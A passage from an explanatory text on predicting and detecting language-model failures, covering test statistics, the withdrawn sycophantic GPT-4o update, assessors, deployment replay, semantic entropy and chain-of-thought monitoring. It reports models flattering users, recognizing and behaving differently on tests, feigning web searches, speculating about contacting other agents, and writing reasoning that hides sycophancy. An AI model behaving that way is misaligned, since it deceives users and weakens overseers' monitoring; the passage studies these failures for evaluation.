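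Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so human judgments of difficulty were useful on average. But the models also failed on very simple items. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level of any task, after allowing for guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items. Its nearly perfect answers to easy science questions were an exception.

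The newer models also declined to answer less often. They gave plausible wrong answers where an early model might produce something that was plainly not an answer. People who checked the outputs frequently accepted wrong answers as right. Checking worked well enough to make the model safe to use only on easy additions and many of the anagrams.

These results come from models that date from 2020 to 2023, none of which wrote out long reasoning or used outside tools. Some of the weaknesses documented in such models have since disappeared. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* repeated a comprehension test that earlier work had used to show how models fall short of people, and the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5 got everything right. A list of known failures therefore goes out of date, and a user who learned it may avoid requests that now work.

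People and models still find different tasks difficult. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025), 67% of people correctly answered "lantern" to a Japanese quiz question, but GPT-4o often answered "torch". *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives a starker example with 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, even though both models were among the strongest at reasoning and coding. The puzzles require repeated looking, so the results are little evidence of how models handle text, but a user who had seen either model write software would hardly expect it to fail at counting loops.

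The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such capabilities "jagged". *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the type of failure matters as well as the number, because people can anticipate and correct errors they understand. By that reasoning, a model that makes fewer errors can still be harder to work with if those errors make no sense to its users.

### What 3,000 clean tests can prove

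Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failures. The failure rate p could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests.

According to Chatterji and colleagues, users of ChatGPT's consumer plans sent an average of about 2.6 billion messages a day in late June 2025. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 2.6 million of those would fail each day. This is the upper bound from the tests at that level of confidence, and the true number could be zero. To bring the bound down to 1,000 failures a day, the developer would need nearly eight million tests without a failure.

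Tests can easily miss a real problem. If one reply in 10,000 fails, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 tests will find no failures, but a service that sends about 2.63 billion replies a day would produce about 263,000 failures daily.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users send. Passing 3,000 tests made by rewording ten questions 300 times each is much weaker evidence than passing 3,000 randomly sampled ones. Even with a random sample, the bound applies only to use as a whole. Chatterji and colleagues classify 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about 57 of them. If none of those 57 led to a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for that subject would still be about 5%.

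Developers rarely test models on a random sample of users' requests. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real settings. Some tests are out of date or cover a narrow set of tasks, and sometimes the questions were already in the model's training data.

The problem is worse if the model can recognize tests. Test questions often have a recognizable form, such as neat wording or four lettered options, and training can teach a network to respond differently to that form without any intention to deceive. If a model recognizes 90% of the tests and never fails on those, only 300 of the 3,000 tests are informative about ordinary use. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises to 1%, or 26 million failures a day, and adding more tests that the model recognizes would not lower it.

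### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows how a failure can get past several kinds of testing at once. The company released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

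OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the automatic evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good before the launch. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares the results.

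OpenAI also had experienced staff chat with the model, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the model because trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

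Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automatic evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That seems right for this launch, but it's hard to turn into a rule. OpenAI didn't report in either of its accounts how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so we can't tell how much weight their unease deserves.

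A larger A/B test would probably not have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's update, because the test measured user approval. If users like flattery, a larger test only measures their approval more precisely. The update also combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI thinks the combination may have caused the sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavior problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give early feedback. It also admitted that it had not announced the update and that its release notes had too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

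### Unpredictable, untested or undisclosed

Almost everything that went wrong with GPT-4o was predictable in principle. Sharma and colleagues had published tests for sycophancy in 2023, and OpenAI could have run similar tests before the launch. Testing could also have found glitch tokens. A vocabulary is a finite list, so once people knew about the problem, they could search the list for tokens that behave strangely.

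Other failures are unpredictable for outsiders because companies don't disclose information that would help predict them. The developer can check whether a system prompt changed overnight, or whether the training text mentions a fact once or a thousand times, but users and researchers without access to the prompt or the text can't.

Some uncertainty would remain even with full access, because sampling is random. Requests can also leave out something that the answer depends on. Majumdar (2026) argues in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much of the uncertainty about the right output the context can resolve. More context can raise performance, but some tasks are inherently ambiguous. If a user asks for a funny wedding toast, the model could learn from more details that the groom hates jokes about his job, but two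 guests may still disagree about whether the toast is funny. This ceiling limits how often a model can succeed, though a developer can still predict that vague requests will fail more often than precise ones.

Another obstacle is the number of possible requests. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token messages. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test, and a conversation can run to thousands of tokens. Any forecast for a new request therefore has to rely on its resemblance to requests already tried, and small changes in wording can make that resemblance misleading.

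## How far can failures be forecast before a model answers?

A developer deciding whether to release a chatbot wants to know how many of its next million replies will fail, while a user about to ask it for the dose of a medicine wants to know whether that one reply will. A forecast can be good for one purpose and useless for the other. For example, the monitor that gave every reply a score of 0.05 matched the overall failure rate but did not distinguish good replies from bad ones.

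### Assessors

An assessor is a model that predicts, from the request alone, whether another model will succeed. To build one, researchers run a chatbot on thousands of questions, grade the answers, and train a classifier on the questions and grades. The classifier can then estimate the chance of success on a new question before the chatbot answers it.

An assessor that works from the raw text may learn that models tend to fail questions with chemical formulas, which doesn't help much with questions about law. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each question by what it demands. Its rubrics rate questions on 18 scales from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent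 person would need to answer it. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

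The ratings also make it possible to measure a model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers take the questions at each level and drop those that rate higher on any other scale, so that a failure is more likely to be about the science. They then fit a falling curve to the model's success rate at each level l:

P(success) = σ(k(a − l))

Here σ is the function that turned reward scores into preferences, k sets how steeply the curve falls, and a is the ability, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower that percentage to below 40, but the ability would still be 4.3. The 18 abilities together form the model's profile. If a question demands 4 on a scale where the model's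 ability is 2, the model will probably fail, and the gap on that scale explains why.

To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the 19 ratings for each of 15 language models. They compared these forests with two assessors that used the text of the question. The table gives the average AUROC, with more weight on the more accurate language models.

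| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Full text (a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| An average of standard word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings ranked questions no better than the full text on familiar tasks, but they did better when the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The assessor based on word vectors then did slightly worse than chance. Its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, so what it had learned on the other benchmarks tended to rank questions in the wrong order. With the ratings, AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. These figures come from the 2025 preprint. The work has since appeared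 in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*.

An AUROC of 0.84 across 20 benchmarks may overstate how well the assessor separates similar questions. Some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a forecaster using only each benchmark's average score would beat chance. A user choosing between two wordings of the same tax question needs a finer distinction, which these results don't measure.

### How surprising the request is

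An assessor of this kind needs another model to rate the request. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, use only the probabilities that the model under test assigns to the request itself. As the network processes a message, it computes a probability for every next token, even though the user has already supplied that token. The surprisal of a token is

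surprisal(tᵢ) = −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. The researchers also use entropy, which is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is high when many continuations are plausible.

One study used figurative language to test the idea that irregular surprisal marks places where a model is likely to misread the text. Seven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, classified phrases as literal or figurative. "Spilled the beans", for example, is figurative in a story about a secret and literal in a story about a dropped tin. A small neural network then predicted the models' mistakes from the average and highest values of surprisal, entropy and two related measures across the sentence. Another version added features of the phrase, such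 as whether surprisal falls steadily through it, as expected in a fixed idiom.

The table shows F1 scores for idioms. F1 combines the share of failures that the classifier predicts with the share of its predicted failures that occur, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | Average log probability only | Sentence features | Phrase features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 72.9 | 75.5 | 71.6 |
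| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0 | 5.7 | 27.6 |

The F1 scores for small models overstate how well the methods predict failure. If a model fails on a share p of sentences, predicting failure on every sentence gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). On one dataset, nearly every method scored 98.9 for Llama 3.2 1B, including the crude ones. Always predicting failure would give the same score if the model failed on 97.8% of the sentences.

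The phrase features do help forecast failures in larger models, but someone must first mark the difficult phrase, as was done in the datasets but not in users' messages. Mi and colleagues suggest that software might learn to find the phrase. Even then, surprisal seems better suited to predicting misreadings than missing facts, since a question about an obscure researcher's birthday can be easy to read.

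### Asking the model itself

The simplest way to forecast failure is to ask the model whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports three experiments. In the first, models estimated their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, then attempted the tasks in separate conversations. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in reasoning models so that they couldn't solve a task before giving an estimate. The models were overconfident, as noted earlier, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though the Claude family showed some improvement.

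The second experiment attached financial stakes to the estimates. A model received nine offers of work in a row and could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar for each accepted task it solved and lost a dollar for each one it failed. It saw the results of the tasks it had accepted. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would earn about 50 cents per offer.

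By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more selective, which let it use its modest ability to tell which tasks it could solve, though that ability had not improved. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates and made roughly no profit. All the models chose sensibly given their own estimates, so the losses came mostly from overconfidence. Overconfidence is easier to fix from outside than a poor ranking of tasks, because a developer can replace each estimate with a lower one, which would not improve the ranking.

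The third experiment used 500 software repair tasks with many steps, and the models gave a new estimate after each step. Only four of the ten models ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than at the first step, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

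### Replaying real conversations

A developer can estimate a new model's failure rate without predicting which replies will fail, by giving the model a large sample of real requests and counting the failures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this with past ChatGPT conversations.

The forecast starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, taken after software has removed identifying details. Each conversation is cut off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes the next reply. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks the reply for each kind of misconduct on a list, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new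 model to get the observed rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 categories before looking at the observed rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They also made forecasts in hindsight for earlier models. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates was 0.91.

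A high correlation is fairly easy to achieve because some categories are far more common than others in every model. A harder test compares replay with the assumption that the new model will behave like the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less.

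Replay was better at forecasting whether a problem would grow or shrink than OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Of the 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5 that both methods could forecast, replay got the direction right for 12 and the challenging prompts for 7.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the requests then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test setup. Differences in the setup explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the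 worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The setup is hardest to get right when the model uses tools. A command that reads a file needs the file, and an unreleased model should not send real emails during a test. The researchers therefore used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on coding sessions by OpenAI employees by asking another model to pick the real session from a pair. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, and records of earlier tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

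Replay also makes tests much harder for a model to detect. When prompted to identify tests, GPT-5.2 flagged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

### The riskiest of 100,000 requests

Counting bad replies doesn't give a useful estimate of how often a failure occurs if it never appears in the sample. With 100,000 replayed conversations, the lowest rate OpenAI says it could estimate is 0.001%, or one bad reply. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* therefore favors conventional tests for rare but severe failures.

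Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each request. Because the model samples its replies, a request that gets a good reply once might get a bad one if it is sent 10,000 times. They call the probability p of a bad reply to a given request its elicitation probability. If p is one in a billion for one request and one in a thousand for another, a test that samples a single reply to each would probably find no difference between them.

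The forecast depends on how the highest p grows as the number of requests, n, increases. The researchers convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. The statistics of extreme values suggest that for many distributions the highest score grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

highest ψ ≈ c + d ln n

In terms of the probability itself, this is a power law:

−ln(highest p) ≈ e^(−c) / n^d

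The researchers estimate c and d from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 requests the riskiest 1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the single riskiest has a p of 10⁻⁴. Going from one request in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4 (ignoring the minus sign). Reducing it by another third for each of the next two tenfold steps gives 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast p for the riskiest of 100,000 requests is about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or one bad reply in 60, even though the test would probably not have produced any bad replies.

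Most of the experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which are misuse rather than ordinary use, but the method works the same way for other failures. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

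In those experiments, p was the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick to compute but usually tiny. The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test. They sampled at least 100 replies to each request and looked for a telltale word. The average error in this test was only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5.

Another experiment came closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. They then forecast the highest probability of a bad choice under any of the prompts. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than the good one.

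The forecasts have no margins of error and depend heavily on which ten requests happen to score highest. The method also assumes that the riskiest requests are extreme examples of what the test already contains. Glitch tokens would break this assumption. If one request in 50,000 contains such a token, a test of 1,000 requests will probably include none, and the ten highest scores won't reveal the problem. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They expect the line to continue to billions of requests, but nobody has checked that.

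### When the model or its users change

A developer can also forecast a failure rate by averaging an assessor's estimates over many requests. On new benchmarks, estimates from Zhou and colleagues' assessor differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that fails 30% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time. But four points is more than a hundred times GPT-5.4's observed rate of calculator hacking, so an assessor with that much error can't forecast such rare failures. Replay can, but it produces a single rate for all users, so it doesn't help a user judge the risk for a particular question.

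When a new model comes out, the ratings of the questions remain valid, but someone has to run the model on the questions and retrain the assessor. With the ratings already available, training took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on one processor for the assessor that used the full text. Mi and colleagues' classifier and Jones and colleagues' scores also have to be redone, because the new model assigns different probabilities to the same words. Self-forecasts need no rebuilding, but a correction for overconfidence that suits GPT-4.1 may be wrong for Claude.

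Replay is meant for a change of model, and it is less accurate when the users change. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with three GPT-5 models. The forecasts missed by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, and were right about which of two models behaved better 63.9% of the time. This is encouraging for outside researchers, who can't get ChatGPT's records, but they would need access to the model before its release to make a real forecast.

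Even recent conversations can be a poor guide to future rates of misconduct. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The researchers think they should have used only the latest conversations, rather than conversations from a longer period.

Users also adapt to the model. If a new chatbot is better at tax questions, people may start to bring it harder ones, and no record of past conversations will contain them. Replay also doesn't show how a user would react to the new reply, because it stops after that reply. The researchers simulated further turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

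## Which signs of error appear in the model's words and probabilities?

Once a chatbot has written a reply, a monitor can examine more than the request. It can look at the probability of each token, ask the model how sure it is, or have the model answer the same question ten times and compare the answers. If the model wrote out its reasoning, the monitor can read that too. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 ways to detect hallucinations and sorts them by whether they need only the text, token probabilities or activations.

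### Token probability and entropy

If a model is torn between "Canberra" and "Sydney", its probabilities show it. The simplest score for a reply of N tokens is the average log probability:

(1/N) × Σ ln P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Log probabilities are averaged over tokens because the probability of a whole reply shrinks with length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token reply has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token reply 0.12, but the average log probability is −0.105 for both. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

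Entropy can be computed over whole replies s as well as over next tokens:

H = −Σ P(s) ln P(s)

Entropy mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about fact, so it can be higher for a question the model would always answer correctly than for one where its answers conflict. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a user asks for the capital of France and the model would write "Paris" with a probability of 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "The capital is Paris" with 0.3. The entropy is 1.09 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the user asks for a stranger's birthday and the model would write "14 March" or "3 July" with a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is only 0.69 nats.

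Token probabilities can also be high when the statement is false. A sentence with the wrong birthday is as conventional as one with the right birthday, and most of its tokens are easy to predict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that the log probabilities of hallucinated and non-hallucinated replies differed by less than 0.01 nats on average. Token probabilities also fail to reveal repetitive loops, since the probabilities rise as the text gets worse.

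Some companies don't release token probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests computing the entropy of the answer with a separate, open model. This takes little compute, but it measures how predictable the text is for the open model, whose uncertainty may be low where the chatbot's was high.

### Confidence stated in words

A monitor can ask the model to attach a percentage to its answer. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few tokens. But the percentage is itself generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities or the model's success rate. Most models were overconfident in the experiments where they estimated their chances on programming tasks. Li and colleagues found that the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly between tasks and models.

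Post-training can make calibration worse, as OpenAI's multiple-choice results for GPT-4 showed. The formula for preference training shows one way this could happen. Suppose a base model gives the more familiar of two answers a probability of 60%, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If judges who can't check the facts score the familiar answer one point higher, training with β = 1 raises its probability to about 80%, even though it is still right only 60% of the time.

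GPT-4's results concern the probabilities of answer letters, which users never see. A well-calibrated model could still write "I'm certain" before every answer. Researchers try to avoid this problem with a method called P(True). They ask the model whether a proposed answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to the token "True", instead of asking for a percentage. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method seemed to work better in larger models.

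Users notice when a reply is presented misleadingly, at least if they have been looking for errors. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) had 193 people write prompts intended to provoke hallucinations and rate the replies. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants gave factual accuracy an average of 0.34 and the absence of deceptive presentation only 0.09. Nobody checked the replies, so these ratings show how reliable they seemed to the participants, who may have missed errors.

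### Asking the same question again

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, so at least two were wrong. Sampling several answers to the same question is a general test for such errors, based on the assumption that a model with little information about a fact will give different answers.

Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning wrong claims that vary arbitrarily with the random choices made during sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

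One widely used method, SelfCheckGPT, samples several more replies and checks whether they support or contradict the main one. A cruder method counts the words the replies share. Like token entropy, it can treat replies with the same meaning as different, since "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" share only one word.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The procedure has three steps:

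1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar's team used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgment, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to one, and compute the entropy over the groups:

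SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here, c stands for a group. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace P(c). In the 2024 tests, this version did about as well as the full one.

Suppose that ten answers about a birthday fall into a group of six that say 14 March, a group of three that say 3 July, and a single answer that says 9 May. Using the shares gives

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 0.90 nats

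Ten answers with the same meaning form one group, so the score is −(1 × ln 1) = 0, however much the wording varies. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30.

But if all ten answers name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the score is also 0, because the calculation uses only the model's output and doesn't check it against the facts. Müller and colleagues make the same point about consistency checks in general, which detect inconsistency and treat it as a stand-in for error. Sampling more answers doesn't help, and neither does lowering the alarm threshold, because no threshold can separate a correct reply from a wrong one if both score 0. Farquhar's team said the method isn't meant to catch consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training text.

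A high score doesn't always mean the reply is wrong. In the birthday example, 14 March may be correct, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would still raise an alarm. The grouping can also be wrong. When asked about the launch of a television service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The judge put these answers in separate groups, although the user probably needed only the year.

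Longer replies are harder to score because they make many claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers used a language model to extract each claim and write questions that it would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version that sorts 25 sampled replies by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither. With only three groups, the score can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. If all 25 replies repeat a false claim, the score is again 0.

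The main tests used five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, and six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over whole replies and 0.698 for P(True). Since consistent errors also counted as failures, the researchers conclude that arbitrary errors made up a large part of the models' mistakes.

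### Results on newer models

Later tests gave mixed results. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) used questions on trivia (TriviaQA), biology (BioASQ) and medicine (MedicalQA). The table gives the AUROC for three small models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model and sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, probability of the reply | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
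| Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 3 4B, semantic entropy | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

Semantic entropy predicted Llama's errors far better than the probability of the reply did on trivia questions, but no better on medical questions. Llama answered 64% of the trivia questions correctly and only 22% of the medical ones, so semantic entropy had no advantage on the questions where a warning would have been most useful.

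Hussain and Kantarcioglu report much weaker results for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. Replies in RAGTruth are supposed to follow documents supplied with the request. HaluBench contains questions from several fields.

| Sign | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
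| Agreement across samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Most of these figures are close to chance. Across twelve models, agreement averaged 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.56 on HaluBench.

The design of the tests may explain much of this. Each dataset has one fixed count of sound and hallucinated replies, although the tests covered twelve models, so the labelled replies probably came with the dataset. If so, the test measured Llama's uncertainty about text that another system or a person had written. A model's uncertainty about its own answer may be low even when someone else's answer is wrong. Each TruthfulQA question comes with a true and a false answer. Semantic entropy as Farquhar's team defined it depends only on the question, so it would give both answers the same score, and its AUROC would have to be 0.5.

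The results therefore suggest that a monitor can't easily use one model's uncertainty to check text that the model didn't write, but they don't show that these signs fail on a model's own replies. The tests in both tables also used open models, so the figures may not carry over to large commercial systems.

### Faulty grading and leaked answers

To calculate an AUROC, researchers have to decide which replies are wrong, and a poor rule can make a detector look better than it is. Many studies have used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that a reply and a reference answer have in common, in the same order. The score combines the share of the reply that matches (P) and the share of the reference that matches (R):

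F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A reply that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. Suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". The reply "Fado is the national music of Portugal" has seven words, one of which matches, so precision is 1/7, recall is 1 and the score is 0.25. The rule therefore marks this correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998", the wrong answer "1 October 1989" scores 0.67 and passes.

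*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this rule with a language model that judges whether each answer is correct. Three people checked 200 answers and judged that 40% of those ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% of those the model flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably score better on ordinary answers.

The researchers then retested the detectors, using the model judge to grade the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score. The average AUROC of semantic entropy changed less, falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama.

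Reply length is part of the problem. ROUGE consistently marked replies of more than 100 tokens as wrong, whether or not they were correct, so a detector that responded to length would appear to find hallucinations. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the reported AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, although repetition adds no new falsehoods.

Length also predicted errors in these tests, even when a model judged the answers. The average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to the 0.732 for semantic entropy. For Llama, the variation in length scored 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy. The prompts asked for concise answers, so long ones were unusual. Length would probably be a poorer guide in ordinary conversations, where users often want long replies.

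Other tests reveal the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of their six collections put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, comparing the wording of the two answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. A classifier based on token probabilities scored 0.87 on HaluEval but 0.52 on RAGTruth, where the prompt contained no answers.

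The paper's results need some caution because its text and table disagree. The text gives a range of 0.43 to 0.57 for every method on RAGTruth, but the table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The text also describes the wording comparison as no better than chance on HaluBench, where its score in the table is 0.77.

A detector's score can also depend on how a study treats "I don't know." *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, whereas Li and colleagues leave them out, so the same replies can produce different scores. Li's team tries to reduce such differences by running all 16 methods on 17 datasets with the same prompts and grading. They found that the best method depended on the task and the model, so a detector's score on a trivia test is weak evidence of how well it will do on summaries or code.

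### Written reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought can show problems that don't appear in its answer. For example, the model might call a date a guess in its chain of thought, then state it as fact in the answer. The chain of thought might also contain a faulty step that a second language model can detect.

Companies already check models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought", for misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a difficult security test, 43% of sampled runs by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, included speculation about other AI agents and the possibility of contacting them. A monitor limited to the final answers could easily have missed this.

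However, a model's written reasoning need not mention everything that influenced its answer. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation it couldn't do and mentioned having got a particular answer. The model wrote out steps that led to the same answer, but its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the user's figure. The steps looked like an ordinary calculation, so a monitor that read them would not detect the sycophancy.

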